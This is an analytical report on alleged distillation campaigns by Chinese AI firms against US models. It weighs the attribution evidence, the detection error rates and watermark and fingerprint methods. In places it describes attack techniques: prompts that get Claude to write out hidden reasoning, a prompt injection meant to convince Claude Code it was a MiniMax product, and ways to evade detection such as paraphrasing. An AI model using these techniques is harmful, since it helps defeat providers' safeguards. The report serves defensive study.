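According to Help Net Security, the agencies describe central systems that sent each request through whichever route was available and had quota left. The operators also removed identifying information from the requests. A provider that blocks an account may therefore see the traffic stop while the same campaign continues through a cloud platform or moves to a competitor's model. Each company holds only part of the record, so someone would have to combine the parts to see the whole campaign.

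### Lawful subsidiaries in Singapore

Some Chinese companies can get access through overseas subsidiaries without disguising who they are. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both providers confirmed this to the newspaper, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with alleged links to China's military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in a US court as "arbitrary and capricious", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*.

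The sales were legal. The Pentagon's list does not by itself stop an American company from selling AI services to a listed group's foreign subsidiary. US export controls at the time applied to particular entities and places, and Singapore was not restricted. A subsidiary incorporated there operates under Singaporean law and can sign contracts that its parent in mainland China cannot. US policy did block access to a few frontier models, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to The News International.

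*OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) calls this a gap in US export controls. OpenAI defended its policy, telling the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". It blocks direct access from mainland China but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its safeguards and monitor for misuse. Google said it offers its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under a policy that forbids distillation, but conceded that geographical limits alone do not stop sophisticated users.

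On this route the provider knows the customer's legal name and has a contract to enforce, but it can't see whether staff in Singapore send the answers to colleagues in China who train models. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and it says it reported the activity to the US government. Those users may or may not have been customers through the Singapore subsidiary.

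Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned subsidiaries closes the lawful route. Yet Anthropic alleges that Alibaba ran the largest reported campaign through fraudulent accounts. If that is right, the ban did not keep Alibaba away from Claude. A ban may still reduce distillation overall, but it gives the remaining users a reason to hide who they are, and hidden users are harder to question or cut off than lawful customers.

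### The campaigns, company by company

Accusations against Chinese developers go back to early 2025, when OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts suspected of distillation. DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

Three American providers gave further accounts of distillation in February 2026. OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' China committee a memo, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". According to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee for an April hearing, OpenAI used the memo to accuse Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. Google reported a campaign of about 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Anthropic reported much larger figures and named three companies.

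The US government published its fullest list on 8 September 2026, in joint advisory AA26-251A from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table below combines their account with the figures that Anthropic published in February and gave Congress in June.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Teacher models named by the agencies | What the agencies say they helped to train | Period given by the agencies |
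|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Kimi K2 and K3 | Since at least mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Claude and Gemini | M2 | Late 2025 |
| Alibaba | Over 28 million | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | – | Claude and GPT-5 series | Step 4 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
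| Z.AI | – | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Reasoning | By mid-2026 |

**DeepSeek** has been accused for the longest time, but Anthropic attributes less than one per cent of the exchanges in its February report to the company. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces something like a reasoning trace even when the provider hides the original. It says DeepSeek also requested acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, for example about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

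The agencies add that DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost. At the length and prices assumed for MiniMax in the worked example above, the output from the 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted would have cost only about 3,400 to 5,600 dollars. That would barely change the published figure, though DeepSeek could have spent far more on other providers' models, and collecting and filtering the answers also costs money. Even a small number of exchanges could still have brought a large benefit, since Muennighoff and colleagues obtained their gains in *s1* with only 1,000 examples.

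According to Anthropic, **Moonshot** used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different kinds, which made it harder to recognise them as one campaign. The prompts covered programming, data analysis, tool use and image interpretation. Moonshot later used more targeted prompts to try to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2. Michael Kratsios of the White House had already made the accusation about Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's improvement.

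**MiniMax** accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, mostly on programming and tool use. Anthropic says it detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies read that switch as a sign that MiniMax was watching for new releases and had its systems ready. This is reasonable, but the switch is weak evidence about training, because a company using Claude Code for its own programming, as MiniMax reportedly did, would also want the newest version. The agencies also allege that MiniMax used prompt injection, which hides misleading instructions in the text given to a model, to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

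In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress that **Alibaba** had generated more than 28 million exchanges with Claude through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Free Press Journal. That is more than the February totals for the other three companies combined. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users the same month, so two competing providers had concerns about the same company. But OpenAI spoke only of potential distillation, and may have looked more closely at Alibaba because of Anthropic's accusation.

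The agencies themselves say that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve software engineering, customer-service conversations and the creation of images and characters. Alibaba's researchers had openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in their April 2025 paper, but this does not confirm the later allegations about Claude or false accounts.

**StepFun and Z.AI** do not appear in Anthropic's February report. The agencies say that StepFun distilled at least nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model. They say Z.AI collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would make its campaign one of the larger ones by volume, but they don't give the number of exchanges or accounts needed for a comparison with Anthropic's counts.

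### How far the accounts support one another

All the exchange counts in the table come from Anthropic, an interested party. Anthropic says it used technical records to link each of the February campaigns to a company with high confidence, and that "in some cases" industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It does not name the partners or say which cases they confirmed. The partners' observations provide some corroboration, but outsiders can't check them or tell which companies they concern.

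The advisory has the backing of three government agencies, but parts of it closely match what Anthropic published seven months earlier. Both describe MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and the prompts that ask a model to imagine its reasoning. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also cite industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The advisory probably repeats a provider's evidence on these points, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

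In other parts of the advisory, the agencies go further than Anthropic's February report, describing StepFun's pools of employee accounts, Z.AI's use of recent models and the distillation of Gemini and Grok. The agencies may have records from other providers or their own intelligence, but the advisory doesn't give a source for each model it lists.

Some entries in those lists are also odd. Moonshot's list has 18 items, which CyberScoop reports as 18 different models, but "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" are two names for the same Google model. The list also includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would be a strange choice of teacher for a campaign that began around mid-2025. The lists may have been compiled carelessly, and the main accusation could still be true, but they are weak evidence about any particular model.

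The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale reflects the effort a company put into collecting answers, but it doesn't show how much the company's model gained from them.

The agencies also say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses the difference between knowing about a campaign and ordering it. CyberScoop goes further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. The Ministry of State Security's notice shows that at least one part of the Chinese government knew about the reseller market by June 2026, but not that officials knew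 which AI companies were collecting training data there.

### Replies from the companies and Beijing

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry denied the claims and defended distillation as a technique that American developers also use, Associated Press (2026) reported.

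The ministry has a point about American developers. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. The source is an announcement by OpenAI, Musk's opponent in the case, but a court record is easier to check than a provider's private logs. xAI is also an alleged victim of distillation, since the agencies list its Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled.

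CyberScoop also argues that it is awkward for American developers to complain about others training on their models' output. Frontier AI companies themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

Neither comparison addresses the allegation that Chinese companies used thousands of false accounts to get round restrictions on access. The ministry's defence of the technique would not justify such accounts if they existed, and in its general denial the ministry does not explain who operated the ones Anthropic says it found. Anthropic's case depends on whether its records connect those accounts to the companies it named, and not just to a reseller or to employees acting on their own.

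## Proving who sent the queries

When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, it explained in a few sentences how it had identified them. It released none of the records behind its conclusions except one approximate prompt. Outsiders can still consider what each kind of record could prove.

The public accusations combine three claims that need different evidence: that a single operator coordinates a set of accounts, that the operator works for a named company, and, most seriously, that a government directed the work or knew about it. A provider's logs are good evidence of coordination and sometimes point to a company, but they contain very little about governments.

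### What the provider's records can show

A provider sees the IP address that each request comes from. If 300 accounts use the same few addresses, one operator may be running them all. But a university, VPN service, cloud data centre or reseller can also put many unrelated people behind a few addresses. An address registered to the accused company would be much better evidence. Anthropic mentions only "IP address correlation", which could refer to either kind of evidence.

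Payment details have similar limits. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. Ordinary customers rarely pay for each other's accounts, but employers and resellers pay for many. The name on a card can also mislead an investigator, because a payment made with a stolen card leads back to the victim of the theft. Ankura (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's September accusations, reports that operators typically created fake accounts with stolen cards, credentials and API keys.

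Request metadata can be more specific than an IP address, which often identifies only a server. Metadata might include a software version, a language setting or a username that a program sends along with the prompt. Anthropic says that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which could identify a person. But names can coincide, users can forge some metadata, and an engineer may use Claude without telling their employer. Matches with several senior people would make it much less likely that one employee acted alone, but Anthropic hasn't said how many people matched or how distinctive the matching details were.

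Timing can reveal that software is controlling a group of accounts. Anthropic describes synchronised traffic in the DeepSeek campaign and thinks the operator was spreading work across accounts to get more done. A company's customer-service software may also run all night and spread its work across several accounts, though normally under the company's own name.

Repetitive prompts aimed at one skill suggest that someone is collecting training data, but researchers running benchmarks also send thousands of similar questions, and many products attach the same instructions to every request. SecureWorld warns that behavioural tests can mistake such customers for distillers and miss real distillers. It also reports that the US agencies saw up to millions of queries on a single topic, which is much harder to explain as a benchmark. Even those prompts show at most why they were sent, not who sent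 them. An American competitor could send the same ones, and Engadget notes that xAI has reportedly admitted training on OpenAI's output.

Anthropic also compared the timing of the campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. A match in timing is weak evidence on its own, because AI companies release models so often that many bursts of queries will precede some company's release. A prediction made before the release would be more convincing. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model, so it could have recorded which of the model's skills it expected to improve.

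Sightings by other providers are potentially the best check, since they come from separate logs. Their value depends on whether the other provider identified the company before hearing Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers. A developer that finds those indicators in its own logs has confirmed that the same operator uses its service too, but it may have accepted Anthropic's view of who the operator is.

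The accused companies could offer innocent explanations for all this. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, so nobody has tested such explanations against the records.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Before investigating an operator, a provider has to find suspicious accounts among many more ordinary ones. Suppose it has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillation campaigns. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the campaign accounts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones (its false-positive rate). This produces 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to a campaign.

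A second indicator of the same strength helps enormously if it is independent of the first. A campaign account is 95 times as likely as an innocent one to trigger each indicator, so each one multiplies the odds by 95:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 95 \approx 0.095 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{999} \times 95 \times 95 \approx 9.0$$

Odds of 0.095 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 9 per cent, and odds of 9 to 1 to about 90 per cent.

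The second multiplication is valid only if innocent accounts that trigger one indicator are no more likely than other innocent accounts to trigger the other. This is rarely true. A firm that uses Claude to sort invoices may send requests at regular intervals, from a data centre, with nearly identical wording, because it automated one task. A provider that treats these as three separate signs of distillation counts the automation three times.

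The effect is large. Suppose half of the innocent accounts that the first indicator flags also trigger the second:

| Test | Campaign accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent indicators | About 903 | About 100 | 90% |
| Two indicators with this overlap | About 903 | 4,995 | 15% |

Groups of accounts can provide much better evidence than single accounts. Many innocent customers send repetitive prompts, but 500 unrelated customers are unlikely to share a payment card and take turns working through one list of questions. Anthropic's claim that it found coordinated accounts is therefore plausible even if its detectors would often be wrong about a single account. But resellers coordinate their accounts too, so evidence of coordination may identify only a reseller.

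### A test on simulated traffic

Outsiders have no real traffic on which to measure these error rates. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, knew of no public dataset that labelled sessions as honest or abusive, so created a simulated one for an imaginary provider. In the simulation, distillation accounts behave like casual users at first and later query the model systematically. When the provider suspends some of them, the more sophisticated campaigns shift their queries to the remaining accounts.

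Lee trained a standard classifier to sort sessions into benign use and eight types of abuse, including distillation. The paper calls this "attribution", but the classifier does not identify who is behind the abuse.

Because about 98 per cent of the sessions were labelled benign, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time when it chose the most probable label, even though it almost never chose distillation. Lee therefore also used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found. Macro-F1 averages this score over all nine classes, so a rare type of abuse counts as much as benign use. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.295, and its F1 for distillation was 0.00.

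The classifier had ranked distillation sessions fairly well, but it nearly always gave "benign" a higher probability. Lee kept the classifier and tried six other decision rules. The best one accepted "benign" only at a probability of at least 95 per cent. Otherwise it picked the type of abuse whose probability exceeded its own threshold by the largest proportion. Macro-F1 rose to 0.489 and the F1 for distillation to 0.65.

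On the simpler task of separating benign from malicious sessions, the classifier found 99.3 per cent of the malicious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Of the sessions it flagged, 77 per cent were malicious, but that was in a test set where 3.2 per cent of all sessions were malicious. If only one in 1,000 were, as in the example above, a classifier with the same error rates would be right about only 9 per cent of the sessions it flagged. A provider could set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more abuse.

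Simulated data can show how a decision rule behaves when abuse is rare and, because the true labels are known, how bad labels affect an evaluation. Lee scored the classifier on a measure that summarises precision and detection across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.993 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the late and partly wrong labels that a real safety team would usually have. A provider could therefore have a good detector without knowing it.

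The simulation cannot show how often real customers look like distillers, because Lee chose the behaviour of both groups. A simulated distillation account has about four sessions a day and a heavy ordinary user about five. They differ most clearly in the pauses between requests, which vary by about 8 seconds for the distiller and 45 for the ordinary user. A real distiller could add random delays to make its pauses vary more. The simulated distillation campaigns also average only about 12 accounts, while Anthropic describes a reseller network of more than 20,000. Lee acknowledges that the detector recovered patterns built into the simulation and that real traffic is likely to be harder.

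### From accounts to a company

Anthropic's wording about Alibaba is more careful than many summaries of it. In a June letter to US lawmakers, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed the campaign to operators "affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen". According to a news story on radio station 93.5 The Lloyd's website, the September accusation was against "operators it linked to Alibaba". An affiliated operator might be an employee following instructions, an employee acting alone or an outside contractor. Evidence that Alibaba paid for the accounts, or that several of its teams used them, would make the company's responsibility much clearer.

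Resellers make this step harder because they put different customers' queries through the same accounts. If a reseller ran 20,000 accounts and metadata connected 200 of them to Moonshot staff, blaming Moonshot for all the traffic would also blame it for queries from academics and hobbyists who bought from the same reseller. Counting only the 200 accounts could miss most of what Moonshot collected. Anthropic has published precise-looking totals for each company without explaining how it divided such mixed traffic, so the totals are less certain than the existence of the campaigns.

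The September accusations include a method that would hide a distiller even better. According to Ankura, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek in some cases secretly passed their own customers' prompts to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved the exchanges for training. These prompts would come from real people asking ordinary questions, so a search for repetitive wording would probably miss them.

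But this method would be easier to connect to a company. Anthropic could type a unique sentence into Moonshot's chat service and look for it in Claude's logs. If it did this repeatedly and the sentences kept appearing, Moonshot's service, or a supplier working for it, would have to be sending them. Ankura also reports an allegation that other laboratories bought transcripts from resellers. An investigator could confirm that only from the resellers' sales records.

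Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published already appears to meet the legal test for the Entity List, which requires "specific and articulable facts". They may be right that it meets this fairly low threshold. But most of the public facts are the providers' descriptions of their evidence, and readers have to trust that the descriptions are accurate.

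### From a company to the state

In their joint advisory of September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI make two different claims about what the Chinese government likely knew. In the summary, they say that six companies extracted data from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the section on attribution, they say the government likely knew that China's AI sector had turned to a distillation strategy.

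The claim that officials knew about distillation in the sector is easy to believe, because Chinese researchers published papers about distilling American models and some developers reportedly asked their regulator where the limits lay. The claim about the six companies goes further if it means that officials knew about particular campaigns and the false accounts behind them, which general knowledge of distillation doesn't establish.

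Neither claim means that Beijing ordered anything, and SecureWorld pointed out that the advisory contains no direct evidence that it did. The agencies emphasise the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but Alibaba is large enough to organise such work without state help. Evidence of state direction might be an instruction from a ministry, public money given for the purpose or testimony from someone involved. The agencies may have secret intelligence about what Beijing knew, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they haven't seen.

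Some press coverage has blurred the difference between Chinese companies and the Chinese state. The White House memo of April 2026, in the passage that PC Gamer quotes, accused "foreign entities, principally based in China". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* turned this into an accusation against China itself. The September advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but CyberScoop paraphrased this as a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy". The difference matters for punishment because a penalty on a company addresses the conduct if the company acted alone, but a company directed by the government may have had little choice.

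### How hacking investigations compare

Governments and security researchers have argued for longer about the evidence needed to blame someone for hacking. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, some independent researchers publicly doubted the claim, partly because the FBI had released so little evidence.

Two recent US advisories on hacking gave outsiders more technical detail. In August, FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force (2026) described a China-linked group that calls itself QTFY. They published details of its infrastructure and indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intrusion, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA, NSA and partners, 2026), published in October, names a Chinese company, Integrity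 Technology Group, as having enabled the hackers, and offers the indicators as downloadable files. Agencies from six other countries put their names to it.

A bank in Madrid can search its own systems for those traces to see whether the same hackers got in. If many organisations find them, the public no longer depends on one victim's account. But the search would not show who gave the hackers their orders, so the public would still largely have to trust the agencies about a government link.

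The distillation advisory's warning signs, as Help Net Security lists them, are mostly patterns of behaviour, such as a new subscription that quickly reaches maximum usage. They can help a provider spot possible distillation, but they don't let an outsider check whether a particular account belonged to Moonshot. Far fewer organisations could check this than in a hacking case, where hackers may leave the same malicious file on hundreds of networks and independent firms can examine it. Only a handful of providers and resellers hold the records of distillation, and those records contain customers' private conversations.

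### What to publish

Anthropic could answer many doubts by releasing more of its evidence, but distillers would read it too. If Anthropic revealed which piece of metadata exposed Moonshot's staff, the next operator could delete or forge it. Even in its short February announcement, Anthropic disclosed that shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped expose DeepSeek's accounts. The US agencies now describe operators who remove identifying information from their requests. These operators may have learned from such announcements, though resellers already had good reasons to hide their customers.

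Providers also have less admirable reasons for secrecy. Lee points out that publishing confirmed abuse reveals how much got through, which can damage a provider's reputation and expose it to legal trouble. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is protecting its detection methods or avoiding embarrassment.

One compromise is to share evidence privately. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Private sharing keeps the details from distillers and lets other providers look for the same operators. It does less to persuade the public, because the recipients are mainly competitors of the accused companies and a government that has already taken a side.

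Providers could safely publish error rates, which would reveal little about how a detector works, and details of closed accounts, which are much less useful to distillers once operators have changed their methods. An independent examiner could inspect the logs in confidence, compare the metadata match for Moonshot's staff with results from the same test on, say, 10,000 ordinary accounts, and publish only how many of those accounts matched equally well.

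## Proving that a model was trained on another model's answers

Even if Anthropic could prove that MiniMax ran every account in the campaign it described, the logs would show what MiniMax collected, but not what it trained on. Researchers who distil openly also discard much of what they collect. Muennighoff and colleagues trained *s1* on fewer than 2 per cent of the answers they collected from Gemini. A company could also collect Claude's answers just to compare them with its own model's.

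The developer's training records would show whether its model was trained on another model's answers, and a court can sometimes order the company to produce them. Anyone without access to those records has to look for traces in the finished model.

### Names, phrases and mistakes

Users sometimes find that a chatbot gives a competitor's name when they ask which model it is. This is not proof of distillation, because a language model has no record of where its training data came from and produces whatever name its training text makes likely. A developer who trained on Claude's answers without deleting Claude's name could end up with a model that gives its name as Claude. The same could happen to a developer who never queried Claude, because people post their chatbot conversations online and developers train on huge copies of the web.

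An answer sold as Kimi's might also name Claude because Claude wrote it. Zhang and colleagues' audit suggested that some resellers swap one model for another, and Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some customers' prompts to Claude. In either case, the name would not be evidence that Kimi was trained on Claude's answers. A distilled model might also never give a rival's name, since a careful distiller can find the name in the training data with a simple text search and delete it.

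Shared phrasing is more useful to an investigator. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of its 200 answers to one set of mathematics problems. If another model does the same, it has probably learned from similar text. But that text could be answers collected directly from Llama, a public collection of Llama's answers, or whatever Llama itself learned the phrase from.

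Similar errors can also have other explanations. Two models may both get a chemistry question wrong because they learned from the same faulty textbook. It would be more suspicious if both invented the same court case, with the same judge and date, because unrelated models are unlikely to make up the same details. Even then, someone may have published one model's answer on a website that the other model's developer later copied.

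Developers can also acquire a teacher's text without meaning to. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of crowd workers who use ChatGPT to do their tasks. Researchers also publish datasets of model answers, so a developer can download Gemini's reasoning traces and train on them without opening a Google account. That may still raise questions about licences and terms of use, but it is very different from running thousands of false accounts.

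An investigator might instead look for passages that the model has memorised, but this is unreliable. According to *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026), a model often fails to reproduce text it trained on and can sometimes complete a passage it never saw. Studies cited in the paper found that statistical tests for whether a particular text was in the training data do little better than guessing on large pretraining datasets.

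### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can prepare better evidence by marking its answers before it sells them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to do this that readers would not notice:

1. Before the model writes each token, the provider's software combines the preceding few tokens with a secret key. The result determines which tokens go on a "green" list.
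2. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often than it otherwise would.
3. The software makes a new list for the next token.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. The method was designed to recognise AI-written text, but in 2024 Sander and colleagues showed that a student model trained on marked text picks up a weak preference for green tokens too. They called this effect radioactivity.

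To test a suspect model, a provider can collect its answers to many prompts and calculate:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Here $g$ is the number of green tokens, $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and $T$ is the number of tokens counted (not the temperature, as in the earlier formulas). A model that never trained on marked text should produce about $\gamma T$ green tokens by chance. The square root is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of green tokens normally varies.

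Suppose the provider counts 10,000 tokens with $\gamma = 0.5$ and finds 5,200 green ones. It would expect 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so $z = 200/50 = 4$. A model that never trained on marked text would score at least that high about 3 times in 100,000. This probability, called the p-value, is not the probability that the developer is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence.

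Chance alone would rarely produce a false alarm at this level, even if the provider tested a thousand models that had not been trained on its model's answers. A wrong assumption in the test is the greater danger.

The formula treats every token as independent evidence. If "check" is green after "let me" and a model writes "let me check" 300 times, the formula counts 300 pieces of evidence when there is only one. Marked text in the prompts can also cause false alarms, because a model that never trained on marked text may copy parts of it into its answers. Sander and colleagues ran the test on such models and got average p-values below $10^{-30}$ when they could see only the models' answers. The false alarms disappeared once they counted each combination of tokens only once and ignored combinations that had already appeared in the prompt.

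The provider must also choose the key before it looks at the suspect model. If it tried 30,000 keys on a model that was not trained on its answers, it would expect one of them to give a score of 4 or more. Depositing the key with an independent party before selling the answers would rule this out.

### Dilution, rewriting and mixed sources

Marked answers may be only a small part of what a student trains on. Suppose the model in the example trained only on marked text, and its developer adds nine times as much unmarked text. If the excess of green tokens shrinks in proportion, the provider would find 5,020 green tokens in 10,000, and $z$ would fall to 0.4. The provider would have to count a million tokens to bring $z$ back to 4, because $z$ grows only with the square root of the number counted.

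Sander and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter Llama models to test whether a watermark in one model's answers can be detected in a student model trained on them. The training data was about 14 million tokens of questions and answers, and they varied the share that carried the watermark. With access to the student's weights, they got a p-value below 1 in 100,000 when 5 per cent of the text was marked. When they could see only the student's answers, they needed about 10 per cent. Having the weights helps because the investigator can feed marked text into the student and examine its prediction at every token. This makes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 easier to test than models available only through an API.

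Further training weakens the mark but may not remove it. Sander and colleagues trained a student on data containing 10 per cent marked text, then trained it again on conversations written by people. The typical p-value rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence.

Rewriting is a bigger problem. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), a Qwen model paraphrased a teacher's watermarked reasoning traces before the students trained on them. The researchers set their test to wrongly flag 5 per cent of models that had not learned from the teacher. Using only the students' text, the test caught 90 to 100 per cent of the distilled students after mild rewriting, but at most 33 per cent after moderate or aggressive rewriting. With access to the students' weights, it caught about 55 per cent after moderate rewriting. The watermark was still in the weights, but the provider had only the original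 traces, which no longer matched the text the students had trained on.

A distiller would have little reason not to paraphrase the traces. The students trained on paraphrased traces scored above 77 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68 to 69 per cent for those trained on the unmodified traces. Paraphrasing requires an extra pass through a model that the distiller can run itself.

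Translation might also hide a watermark, depending on which model does the translating. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who collected answers from OpenAI's o1 translated them with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. If OpenAI had watermarked both models' output with the same key, the translation would have restored the watermark.

Mixing answers from several providers dilutes each watermark, but each can still be tested for separately because every provider has its own key. A positive result does not show how the marked text reached the developer. If a provider marks every customer's answers with one key, some of that text will end up on public websites, where the developer could have collected it innocently. Using a separate key for suspicious accounts would make that explanation much harder to believe.

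### A fingerprint designed for the student

The original watermark raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including tokens that would make no sense in the sentence, so strengthening the watermark makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland, wanted to make only the changes that a student was most likely to learn. They adapted an existing technique for making answers less useful as training data.

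The provider does not know which student will train on its answers, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. The stand-in gives each possible next token $t$ a probability $q_t$, and $L$ is the total probability of all tokens on the green list $S$. The adjustment to each token's score is:

$$\Delta_t = q_t\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. Suppose the stand-in gives the green tokens "so" and "thus" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and gives "but", which is not green, 0.3. Then $L$ is 0.7, and the adjustments are +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21. The provider multiplies them by a chosen strength and adds them to the teacher's scores. The formula approximates how much training on each token would increase a student's preference for green tokens.

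Xu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, conversation and programming. In the mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher and answered 7,473 school problems. The stand-in was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was either that same model or a Llama model of similar size.

They also calculated a more cautious p-value. If $n$ is the number of positions tested and $\bar{g}$ the green share, then:

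$$p = \exp\big(-2n(\bar{g}-\gamma)^2\big)$$

When 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, this gives a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 10,000, roughly ten times the figure from the $z$ test. In the experiments, the actual rate never exceeded the one calculated this way.

In their most realistic test, Xu and colleagues used a student from a different model family than the stand-in. The investigator could see only the student's text and did not know exactly which answers it had trained on. They ran 100 trials with fingerprinted answers and 100 with ordinary ones. The new method detected 55 per cent of the distilled students with no false alarms, while the original watermark detected 24 per cent.

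The test produced no false alarms in 100 trials, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The missed cases are the bigger limitation. If an investigator initially put the probability that a developer had used the fingerprinted answers at 50 per cent, a negative result would lower it only to about 31 per cent.

The fingerprint also made the teacher worse. The teacher solved 67 per cent of the mathematics problems at the strength used in this trial, compared with about 80 per cent at a weaker setting. Paying customers would notice such a drop. Xu and colleagues expect providers to fingerprint only the answers to requests they already suspect, but a distiller that also has undetected accounts would then train on a mixture of fingerprinted and ordinary answers. In their tests the fingerprint became weaker as its share of the training data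 fell, and at low shares it was no better than the ordinary watermark. They tested the students immediately after distillation and did not rewrite the teacher's answers, so a determined distiller could probably evade detection better than the one in their tests.

### Looking for a teacher afterwards

Watermarks cannot help with answers that a provider sold before it started marking them. Jang and colleagues at POSTECH, a South Korean university, developed SCOUT for such cases. It needs only the suspect model's current answers and a list of possible teacher models.

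SCOUT compares sentence structure instead of vocabulary. An investigator gives every model the same 200 prompts and replaces the words in the answers with grammatical labels, so "let me try" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. Software counts runs of three to five labels, discards the 15 per cent of patterns that vary least between the candidate models, and builds an average profile of each candidate.

A student may look close to a candidate simply because that candidate writes like everyone else. The score corrects for this:

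$$Z(S,T_k) = \frac{1}{N\,\sigma(T_k)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T_k) - \mu_i(T_k)\big]$$

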